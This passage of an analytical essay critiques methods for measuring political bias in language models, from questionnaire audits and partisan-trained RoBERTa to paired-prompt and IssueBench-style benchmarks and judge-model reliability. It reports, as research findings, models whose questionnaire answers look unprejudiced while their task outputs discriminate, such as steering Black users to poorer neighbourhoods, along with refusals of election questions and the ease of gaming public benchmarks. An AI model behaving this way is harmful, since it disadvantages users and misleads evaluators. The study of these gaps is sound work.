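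The audit does not report the most direct test, which is whether models' questionnaire scores correlate with their directional error, but the published averages are enough to calculate it. Across the 26 models, directional error over all articles correlates at 0.02 with the Compass economic score and at 0.08 with the SapplyValues progress score. Phi-3.5 Mini, whose labels are by far the furthest left, accounts for more than half of the variation in directional error, but without it both correlations are still close to zero, at about −0.02. These results are consistent with decoupling, but how strongly they support it depends on how large a link the audit could have detected.

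### What 26 models can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With 26 models, that requires a true correlation of about 0.5, which is large for two such different measurements. If the true correlation were 0.3, the audit would have had about a one in three chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 models.

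The confidence interval around the first version's 0.065 runs from about −0.33 to 0.44, so the data are compatible with no link and with a moderate link in either direction. Sakhawat and colleagues also estimate power after the fact from the effects they observed, but this adds no information beyond the p-value. Any regression of this kind with p = 0.066 would have an estimated power of roughly 45%.

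The slope is more informative than the correlation because it is in units that a reader can judge. In the recalculated data, a model one point further right on the Compass economic axis labels articles 0.003 steps further right, with a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.07. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o are about three points apart on that axis. Even at the edges of the interval, that gap would correspond to a difference of only about 0.2 steps in their average labels on the seven-step scale. The audit therefore provides evidence against a strong link between economic self-report and the direction of news labels, though its p-values alone do not show this.

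### Models that are too alike

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. Twenty-five of the 26 are in the same quadrant of the Compass, and their economic scores have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points on a 20-point axis. Statisticians call the effect of such a narrow spread range restriction. If r is the correlation in a group with a wide spread, and u is the narrow standard deviation divided by the wide one, the correlation in the narrow group is:

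r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose models existed across the whole Compass, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and their scores correlated at 0.5 with their labelling errors. The audited models have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so u, the ratio of the two standard deviations, is 1.4 ÷ 4 = 0.35. The expected correlation among them falls to 0.175 ÷ 0.884, or about 0.20. The relationship between scores and errors is the same, but differences in scores now account for less of the variation in errors.

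Unreliable measurements shrink the correlation further, which is known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). The economic axes of the Compass and SapplyValues correlate at 0.55, so 0.55 is a reasonable guess for the reliability of either one. If the labelling error has a reliability of 0.6, noise multiplies the expected correlation by the square root of 0.55 × 0.6, or 0.57, which lowers it from 0.20 to 0.11.

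| | Expected correlation | Models needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models spread across the whole Compass, perfect measures | 0.50 | 29 |
| The audited models' narrow spread, perfect measures | 0.20 | about 200 |
| Narrow spread, imperfect measures | 0.11 | about 600 |

The example assumes a starting correlation of 0.5, so it shows only that a substantial link could produce the audit's results, not that one exists. Range restriction makes the slope less certain without biasing it, but an unreliable questionnaire pulls the slope towards zero. Correcting for this by dividing by the reliability of 0.55 would widen the possible difference between GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4o from 0.2 steps to nearly 0.4.

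A correlation between models also cannot detect a cause that affects them all equally. Suppose post-training gives every model the same left-wing disposition, which moves every model's labels a quarter of a step to the left. The remaining differences between models would be noise, and the correlation would be zero, although politics caused the whole shift. Sakhawat and colleagues suggest that the shift comes from shared labelling conventions or training data rather than the models' politics. They may be right, but their regressions cannot distinguish that explanation from a shared political disposition, because both apply to every model.

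The null result is therefore consistent with separate layers, with a modest link that the audit was too small to detect, and with a shared disposition. It supports a narrower practical conclusion than decoupling, which is that a buyer choosing a news labeller from models like these 26 should not base the choice on a Compass score.

### Models trained on partisan text

Researchers can get around the narrow range by changing a model's political leaning and testing whether its behaviour changes too. Feng, Park and colleagues did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) with RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that predicts missing words in a text. They continued its training on news or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right, after using a classifier to remove posts that might be hateful.

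Researchers placed RoBERTa on the Political Compass by having it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and comparing the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Training it on left-wing Reddit posts moved its social score from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved the social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

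The researchers then trained the original RoBERTa and the four left-wing and right-wing versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. All the models used the same task data and settings, so differences in performance should come from the partisan text. The figures in the table are percentages. The overall figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

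| Extra training | Hate speech, overall | Against Black people | Against white people | Against men | Misinformation, overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.74 | not reported | not reported | not reported | 88.80 |
| Left-wing news | 88.75 | 89.93 | 86.22 | 85.63 | 88.61 |
| Left-wing Reddit | 88.78 | 89.84 | 85.13 | 86.20 | 87.84 |
| Right-wing news | 88.45 | 88.81 | 86.35 | 86.93 | 86.51 |
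| Right-wing Reddit | 88.34 | 88.03 | 86.86 | 83.69 | 86.01 |

Overall accuracy in recognising hate speech hardly changed, but accuracy on hate speech against particular groups did. The left-trained versions were one to two points better at recognising hate speech against Black people and against LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues add that right-trained versions tended to do better on hate speech against white people and men. They were about one point better on average for white people, but for men the version trained on right-wing news did best of the four and the one trained on right-wing Reddit did worst.

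On misinformation, Feng and colleagues report that left-trained versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones such as CNN, while right-trained versions did the opposite. Some of the figures for single outlets may rest on very few items. The version trained on left-wing news scored 96.30% on *National Review*, which matches 26 correct answers out of 27. If there were only 27 items, one more mistake would lower the score by almost four points.

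This is better causal evidence than a correlation between 26 finished products, because the researchers changed only the training text. But changing the text also changed the model's vocabulary and its knowledge of each side's arguments. A model trained on a lot of left-wing news might recognise a false claim in a right-wing outlet because the claim is unfamiliar, without having anything like a political opinion. The study shows that partisan text can change both the Compass score and the errors on a task. It did not test whether a larger change in one predicts a larger change in the other, and four partisan versions would be too few to test this.

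Comparing overall and group results also matters for combined audits, because a political effect can raise errors on one group and lower them on another, leaving the total almost unchanged.

### Political roles

Assigning a role is an easier way to change a model's politics. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored −2.73 on the economic axis without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. This one model's scores span more than 14 points, compared with about six for all 26 models in the audit by Sakhawat and colleagues.

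The researchers gave the same kinds of roles to eight models and had them classify 13,320 texts as hateful or not, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each of ten groups. Changing the political role or its wording moved the average probability of "hateful" by a standard deviation of at most 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls this modest compared with the effects of model size and target group. Still, a shift of 0.13 could change many decisions in a moderation system that removes posts above a fixed probability.

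That figure also pools all ten groups and both classes. If a right-wing role made a model stricter about hate speech against white people and more lenient about hate speech against Black people, the two changes could cancel out. The paper gives results by group only for models without a role, and leaves the correlation between Compass coordinates and performance on each group to a later revision, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern that Feng and colleagues found.

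In a second task, the models judged whether each of 30 debate topics expressed positive or negative sentiment towards its subject. Each role combined an economic and a social position, so the averages in the table overlap.

| Roles included | Change in accuracy from no role |
| --- | --- |
| Libertarian | −0.117 |
| Right-wing | −0.111 |
| Left-wing | −0.099 |
| Authoritarian | −0.093 |
| Centrist | −0.026 |

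An accuracy loss of 0.1 means three more errors across the 30 topics. Left-wing and right-wing roles reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, although they moved the Compass scores in opposite directions. The most likely explanation is that any strong role interferes with the task, or makes the model give the character's view of the subject when the question is about the topic's wording. The averages could hide opposite errors on particular topics, and the paper reports that different roles led to mistakes on different topics.

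In role experiments, unlike training experiments, the instruction to play a Marxist is present during both the questionnaire and the task, so a link between the two may show only that the model follows instructions consistently. Such a link is relevant to a company that deploys a model with a political character, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model's default answers predict its default behaviour.

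### Sexism, racism and moral advice

The gap between questionnaires and tasks also appears outside politics. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They paired each questionnaire with a practical task and compared the two in 16 models, excluding one that could not follow the task instructions.

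To test for sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations, then counted the stereotyped words. To test for racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in being Black or white. They then measured the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to each group, using seven indicators such as income and unemployment. To test morality, they had the models give advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

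Scores on the different questionnaires correlated with one another about as strongly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, for example, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour. Correlations between questionnaire scores and bias in the task were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score on the questionnaire and the highest score of all 16 models on the letters.

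Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. That would explain why the questionnaire misses the bias, but it doesn't fully explain a negative correlation. Model size is a good candidate for explaining that, because larger models tended to give less prejudiced answers but recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between white and Black users rose from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Recalculating from the published scores gives a rank correlation of 0.79 between size and the gap across the 14 open models.

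The task measures knowledge as well as prejudice, so a comparison between models of similar size might give a different correlation. A larger model probably contains more information about which neighbourhoods are rich and which are mostly Black. Its discrimination harms Black users whatever the cause. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, had a gap of 0.01, perhaps because it contained too little information about the cities to discriminate.

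The letters are also a flawed measure, because the printed list of "communal" words, which are counted as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". A letter about a woman therefore gains communal words just from ordinary pronouns, which raises every model's sexism score. With only 16 models, a rank correlation also has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that a reassuring questionnaire score does not guarantee reassuring behaviour, but weaker evidence that the two are negatively related.

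### Questions that fit the behaviour

These failures might come from using questionnaires written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered them 30 times. The answers formed five reliable factors, so noise in the questionnaire was not the problem. Then 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended writing.

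Self-report and the human ratings correlated at 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Contreras corrected for the unreliability of the ratings, which addresses part of the attenuation problem, and the correlations for four of the five factors stayed near zero. The exception was verbosity, at 0.40. Models may be better at reporting how much they write because length is easy to observe and carries no moral judgement, though the study cannot confirm this.

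The paper also reports that, on responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. This is a warning for audits that use a model as the judge, because a questionnaire can seem to predict behaviour when the models answering it and the models judging the behaviour share the same assumptions.

Even if a model's answers correlate with its behaviour, they may not reflect self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less well (0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (0.35). Asking the model about "capable AI agents in general" predicted its behaviour about as well as asking it about itself. On this evidence, models describe how AI assistants usually behave, which is often accurate because assistants behave alike. An audit instead needs information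 about how one model differs from the others.

*Strangers to Themselves* cites several studies in which stated preferences and values predicted behaviour in particular settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* examines why questionnaire answers predict behaviour in some cases but not others. It starts with questions about a specific behaviour, asked in the same session as the task, then replaces them with questions about broad personality traits or moves the task to a separate session. Broad traits predict particular actions only modestly in people too, so a gap between trait answers and behaviour may not be unique to models.

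By that standard, the 26-model audit used a hard test. It used a model's opinions on taxes, religion and punishment to predict how the model would rate the slant of a headline and a paragraph in a separate session, usually on another subject. A more closely matched test would compare a model's view on abortion with its errors on articles about abortion. An auditor could do this topic by topic within a single model, and so would not need hundreds of models.

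Taubenfeld and colleagues made such a comparison for personality. They plotted each model's ratings of individual statements about itself against its behaviour in situations based on the same statements. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour. Matching questions closely to behaviour therefore does not guarantee a link, but it makes the absence of one much more informative.

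### Why the models do not resemble partisans

Sakhawat and colleagues present decoupling as a challenge to expectations based on human behaviour, particularly the hostile media effect, which would lead a left-wing reader to judge a neutral article as too far right. The audited models give left-wing questionnaire answers, yet 24 of the 26 rate articles as further left than their reference labels.

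However, the average shift is a poor test of the comparison. In people, the hostile media effect occurs when opposing sides judge the same coverage and each finds it biased towards the other. Measuring it requires both sides, though not a reference label, and the audit had almost no right-wing models.

Comparing the models with one another is a better test. If the models behaved like partisans, those with the most left-wing scores would rate the articles furthest right, so economic score and directional error would be negatively correlated. The correlation is 0.02, which supports neither this pattern nor its opposite.

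There is also reason to expect a real difference between models and people. A partisan cares who wins and may worry that an article will sway other readers, whereas a model rating a text from −3 to +3 has no obvious stake in the result. The model may use the many discussions of media bias in its training data to estimate what label such a text usually gets. If those discussions describe mainstream outlets as liberal more often than conservative, the model's labels would move left however it answers questions about taxes. This is a guess, but it would explain why models with quite different Compass scores make similar errors.

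The versions of RoBERTa that Feng and colleagues trained resembled partisans in one respect, since they were more likely to flag misinformation when it came from the other side's outlets. Unlike a commercial assistant, which is trained on text from both sides, those models were trained mainly on text from one.

An auditor could test the analogy directly by giving one model a progressive role and a conservative role and having it rate the same articles under each. If the model shows the hostile media effect, the conservative role will move its ratings left and the progressive role will move them right. Because the articles are identical, any error in the reference labels cancels out. The auditor would still have to find out whether the model was judging as a partisan would or acting out what it had read about partisans. One way might be to check whether the effect persists when the role describes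 only policy views and never mentions the media.

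## How benchmarks of open-ended answers compare

Benchmarks of open-ended answers try to measure political slant in longer text, such as the essays and explanations many people ask chatbots for. This slant may not show up in questionnaires, which reduce a model's answer to one of a few options, or in labelling tasks, which reduce it to a number. Researchers write a fixed set of prompts, collect every model's answers and apply a scoring rule to each one. There are often thousands of answers, so another language model usually does the scoring. The researchers then average each model's scores into a single number.

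### One pair of prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses mirror-image requests from opposing political sides. One of its examples concerns the two American parties' healthcare policies. Suppose a model gets two requests, one for an essay arguing that the Democrats' policy is better and one for an essay arguing that the Republicans' is. It answers the first with three detailed paragraphs and the second with five bullet points and a warning that many economists disagree.

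The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and rates them on three criteria:

1. Even-handedness: are the two answers similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence? These are not, so the pair fails.
2. Opposing perspectives: does an answer acknowledge the other side? The Republican essay does, but the Democratic one doesn't.
3. Refusals: did the model decline either request? It did not.

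According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the researchers grade each pair by comparing the probability the judge gives to its next token (a word or part of a word) with a threshold. If the judge gave "even-handed" a probability of 8% and the threshold were 50%, the pair would fail. A model's main score appears to be the share of pairs that pass.

The full test has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Some requests are for research that supports a position, although the evidence may be stronger for one side.

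| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its product's standing instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% has a margin of sampling error of about 1.2 points either way, so the top four are close to a tie. The gap between them and GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance, but the standing instructions shown in the last column may explain part of it. Claude was instructed to be even-handed, and Anthropic found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions, yet Gemini still came first, so the instructions are not essential to a high score.

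The score does not show which side received the better answer. At 95%, about 68 pairs fail, and the score would be the same whether those failures were split evenly between the parties or all favoured the Democrats.

Scores are also close to the top of the scale. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives newer scores from April 2026: 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) still has a section on political even-handedness.

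### Scoring each answer on its own

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. For each topic, one question is neutral, one is mildly liberal, one is mildly conservative, and two use emotionally charged liberal or conservative wording. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal question contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one contains the claim that the country "is being invaded".

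The judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each of the five answers without comparing it to the others. Scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and more on charged ones, especially liberal charged ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so part of every model's score comes from the strictness of the rubric.

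This number does not measure a left-right lean. A model that echoed angry liberals and angry conservatives equally would get a bad score without favouring either side. On Anthropic's test, the same model could score well if it answered both with equal force.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, the same estimate would allow for bias in up to 1% of political responses. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

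### Companies that test their own products

Each company wrote its own definition of bias, chose its own model as judge and tested its own products. Both train their models towards standards similar to those they test. OpenAI built its evaluation "to test and train" models, and Anthropic rewards Claude in training for answers that reveal neither a liberal nor a conservative identity. Such training is a sensible way to improve a product, but it means a rising score mainly shows that the company is meeting its own target.

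Anthropic's test is much easier for outsiders to check than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its prompts and the judge's instructions, so anyone can rerun the test, change the judge or add a rival's model. It also published results in which two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. OpenAI's post contains ten sample questions, the five definitions and the judge's instructions without the detailed criteria, so outsiders can build a similar test but can't repeat the original.

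### Prompts from real users

Academic researchers built a much larger benchmark, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), around writing tasks. They started with 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots and used filters, GPT-4 and human annotators to find the requests for help with writing about politics. They replaced the subject of each request with a blank, which produced 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about". *IssueBench* combines every template with 212 issues in neutral, positive and negative versions ("capitalism", "capitalism being good", "capitalism being bad"), for a total of 2,490,576 prompts.

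The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labels each text from 1 (only arguments in favour) to 5 (only arguments against), with 3 for neutral or balanced texts and a separate label for refusals. A model counts as having a clear tendency on a neutrally worded issue if at least half of its texts on that issue have the same label. The result is a profile of 212 issues instead of a single score.

In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested eight models on a reduced set of 1,000 templates, collecting five answers to each prompt. Every model had a clear tendency on at least 70% of the 212 issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180, writing in favour on 67, against on 44 and neutrally on 69. It wrote against domestic violence and racism, as almost everyone would want, but also in favour of gender-inclusive language, on which Americans disagree. The models were very similar, with the largest average difference between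 any two being 0.02 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

To find out whether these tendencies favour a party, the researchers compared the models' positions on 20 issues with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on a website where volunteers answer political questions. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20. Their average distance was about 0.3 from Democratic voters and 0.8 from Republican ones. This gap is large, although the volunteers may not be typical of either party's voters.

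The paper also reports that on ten issues the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. "More uniform" would be more accurate, because the scale subtracts the share opposed from the share in favour and ignores how strong each text or opinion is. A model that mildly supports something in every text scores +1, while a party whose voters are 70% passionate supporters and 30% opponents scores only +0.4.

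The benchmarks also score counterarguments differently. On 77 of the 212 issues, GPT-4o mini usually added some negative points when the prompt asked for a positive text. Röttger and colleagues treat this as a mild failure to do what the user asked. On Anthropic's test, the same behaviour raises a model's score for opposing perspectives, so a change that improves a model's result on one benchmark could worsen its result on the other.

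### Two tests from 2026

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that most leading chatbots lean left. Of the six models covered in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, a reporter scored the answers, which were limited to 30 words. The percentages are consistent with 30 questions per model, in which case GPT-5.5's 80% is 24 answers. Treating those questions as a sample of possible political questions gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90% for GPT-5.5.

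Three months later, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, reported nearly the opposite about OpenAI's model. On neutrally worded prompts, it wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of 107 policy proposals, more than any of the other five models tested. The study adapted *IssueBench* to the Swedish election, taking most of the proposals from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. Combining the proposals with 77 writing tasks in three versions produced 24,717 prompts for each model.

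The table shows how often each company's model gave one-sided or balanced answers. The figures for the Post's test are numbers of answers, calculated from its percentages.

| Company | Post: only left | Post: only right | Post: both sides | Sweden: mostly neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 2 of 30 | 0 | 28 | 43 of 107 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 0 | 17 | 31 |
| Grok's developer, xAI | 12 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
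| DeepSeek | 21 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI | 24 | 1 | 5 | 77 |

Only OpenAI's rank differs much between the two tests. With OpenAI excluded, Google ranks first and Anthropic second in both, with xAI and DeepSeek well behind. Grok 4.3's results on gender issues are also similar. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights in the Post's test and was far more conservative than the other models on legal gender in the Swedish test.

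Mediaite counted Grok among the most balanced models in the Post's test because its one-sided answers were divided fairly evenly between left and right. But Grok seldom presented both sides in the same answer, so a user who asks one question is unlikely to see both.

### Why OpenAI's results differ

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an independent rerun of the Post's test, removed the test's restrictions one at a time. The Post's instructions had limited answers to 30 words, required 9th-grade language and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The last step kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

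| Conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with the same instructions | similar | 38.0% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Under the last set of conditions, GPT-5.5 presented both sides in 81.1% of its answers. That is compatible with the Swedish result, in which OpenAI's model was mostly neutral on 72% of proposals. The length and form of the answers and the choice of questions could therefore account for most of the contrast. The size of each step in the table depends on the order in which the restrictions were removed, so it doesn't show how much each restriction matters by itself. The person who ran the test wanted to rebut the Post and chose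 the final filter after its results were known, but published the code and data.

Excluding questions changes the reference point as well as the sample. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquering territory, and the Post's rule counts that as balance. An auditor who thinks some questions deserve a one-sided answer would not credit Gemini for it.

The Post's test uses American categories of left and right. Bruinsma and colleagues measure whether a text supports a proposal as worded, whatever the proposal's political direction. Supporting a wealth tax and supporting lower income taxes both count as "pro". A model that was always left-wing could therefore score positive on some proposals and negative on others, while a model that argued for every proposal it was given would score high on all of them.

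There is evidence of the second pattern. Scores run from −2 (against) to +2 (for), and no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. Two proposals about legal gender point in opposite political directions, which makes it possible to separate agreement with a proposal from political lean. The researchers call the prompts neutral, but their example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which sounds like a request for one side.

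| | Add a third legal gender | Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | Agreement: half the sum | Lean: half the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the other five models | +0.83 | +0.79 | +0.81 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.46 | +1.92 | +0.73 | −1.19 |

The other five models supported both proposals about equally, so on average they were ready to argue for whichever proposal they were given and had almost no lean. Grok was about as ready to agree but leaned strongly conservative. The two proposals aren't exact opposites, so this separation of readiness to agree from political lean is approximate. Pairing every proposal with its reverse would allow the same calculation for all 107 proposals.

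The researchers also compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no differences between parties remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The ranking itself may mean little, because the parties' positions are coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a neutral text is always one or two points from every party. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from each party on average, and closest to the party with the fewest strong positions. All 48 distances in the study are between 1.45 and 1.92. OpenAI's mostly neutral model may be closest to the Social Democrats and the Center Party (1.52 each) only because those parties answered more mildly.

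Different model versions could explain part of the remaining contrast. The Post tested GPT-5.5, while the Swedish study used "GPT Chat Latest", a name OpenAI can attach to a new model at any time. The studies also used different versions of Google's and Anthropic's models, but both included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The language differed too, and neither study can separate the effect of language from that of the issues.

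A length limit could also have distorted the Swedish texts, though less severely than the Post's 30-word limit. Bruinsma and colleagues capped answers at about 1,024 tokens and kept texts that ended at the cap. One task asked for 1,000 words, which usually takes far more than 1,024 tokens in Swedish. If a model put its counterarguments at the end, the judge may have seen only one side of the argument.

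The difference in categories probably matters more than the use of a human scorer in one test and a model in the other, because a text can mention both sides and still prefer one. In the rerun, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label as the Post on 178 of 180 answers.

### When a model is the judge

Researchers can check a judge model by comparing its labels with people's. For *IssueBench*, two of the researchers labelled 500 texts and disagreed on only 14. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.77 against the agreed labels on macro F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives each label equal weight. Most of its errors confused "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook support for opposition. Its labels are therefore more reliable for which side a text takes than for how strongly the text takes it.

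The wording of the judge's instructions affected the results considerably. Across eight versions, Llama 3.1 70B scored between 0.62 and 0.77, and the smaller Ministral 8B between 0.32 and 0.65. The best version contains a mistake. It gives a text that argues against an issue with one brief concession as a core example of a "2", when it should be a 4. The comparison with human labels suggests that this mistake had little effect on the judge's ratings.

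The Swedish study replaced this judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used it on Swedish texts. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared 540 texts for two people to label as a check on Gemini, but the check isn't complete. The *IssueBench* figures can't substitute for this check because they concern a different judge and English texts.

Agreement between model judges is easier to obtain than agreement with people, and it is weaker evidence. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. But the six models' average score is 89.5%, and when most pairs pass, agreement is likely by chance. Two judges that each passed that share of pairs at random would agree on about 81% of them (0.895² + 0.105²). Against that baseline, 92% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.57, which is respectable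 but less impressive than the raw percentage suggests.

The two judges' overall model scores correlated at 0.86, but there are only six models, and Llama 4 accounts for 79% of the variation in the published scores. The judges also differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but never did what the user asked, or one essay was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Both judges used the same rubric, so Llama 4's 66% depends partly on how Claude applies it.

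A judge can also have its own slant. In Sakhawat and colleagues' labelling task, which resembles judging, Claude 4 Sonnet rated the articles further left than GPT-4o did. If that difference carried over to essays, replacing GPT-4o with Claude as the judge would make every tested model look more left-wing, but their ranking would not change if the shift were the same for all of them.

A judge model's slant could be harder to detect in a paired test. If the judge slightly favors left-wing arguments, it would rate two equally good essays as unequal and rate a pair as equal when the right-wing essay is slightly better. Models that write slightly better right-wing essays would then seem the fairest. Researchers could check for this with pairs of essays that people from both parties have rated as equally good. Using judges from several companies also helps, though they may share a slant.

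Changing the rubric can matter more than changing the judge. In the last stage of *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments. When the judges looked for any preference between the sides, or for a side that got only token attention, 72.6% of the same answers showed at least some preference for the left. On a third rubric, for each answer's overall position, 67.4% were left of centre but only 10.5% were solidly left. These results can all be correct because the first rubric measures whether an answer mentions both sides, the second whether it weighs them equally, and the third whether it reaches a neutral conclusion.

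### Four methods side by side

| | Questionnaire | News labelling | Paired prompts | Issue writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | answers to direct questions about politics | judgements of other people's text | whether both sides get equally good help | which side the model's own texts take |
| Reference point | the inventory's zero point | labels for outlets or articles | the answer to the mirror-image request | the issue as worded, then voters or parties |
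| Realism | low | close to automated news sorting | fairly high for single requests | high if the prompts come from users |
| Cost for one model | 62 short answers per Compass run | 1,063 short answers, plus labels | 2,700 answers and 1,350 comparisons | 24,717 texts in Sweden, over 3 million for *IssueBench*, plus scoring |
| Repeatability | good with one wording, weaker across formats and askers | good with the same articles, but news dates quickly | fairly good, with some variation between runs | good across wordings if the judge stays the same |
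| Ease of gaming | very easy, because the statements are well known | possible by learning outlets' ratings | easy once the prompts are public | harder, but constant hedging counts as neutral |
| Typical false conclusion | "It holds these views whoever is asking" | "It can't recognise right-wing slant" | "A score of 95% means it has no lean" | "It supports the party nearest to its texts" |

A benchmark of open-ended answers works better than a questionnaire for finding out what a model writes for its users. It can cover far more wordings than a typical questionnaire audit, and a developer can run it on each new version to see whether a change in training helped. A Compass score adds little to what the benchmark shows about the model's answers or the effect of training.

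A combined audit is more useful when the question is whether one kind of bias implies another. Three models appear in both the 26-model audit and Anthropic's test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are six points apart on the economic axis of the Compass, yet they scored almost the same for treating opposing requests evenly (97% and 96%). GPT-5 is much closer to Gemini on that axis but scored only 89%. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, and the two studies used different settings. A combined audit could test the relationship by measuring Compass position and even-handedness in the same model versions under the same conditions.

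An audit could use paired prompts as its behavioural task, alongside news labelling or instead of it, to measure how evenly a model treats the two sides. The judge should also record which side got the better answer in each failed pair. A questionnaire score shows the direction of a model's lean, so it can predict a lean in behaviour only if the behavioural score shows direction too.

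## From tested model to deployed product and its users

Most of the tests described so far queried a model through an API, but most people use the finished product, which can respond differently. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, found that assistants refused election questions at different rates depending on whether the questions went through the API.

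### What a product adds to a model

| Part of the product | What it does | How it could change a political result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | gives the model standing instructions | can call for balance, caution or bluntness |
| Web search | adds pages found for the question | the answer may repeat the slant or emphasis of those pages |
| Memory | carries details over from earlier conversations | can reveal the user's politics without a new cue |
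| Personalisation | applies the user's settings or location | a request for short, direct answers may remove the other side's case |
| Routing | picks one of several models for each request | political questions may go to a model the auditor never tested |
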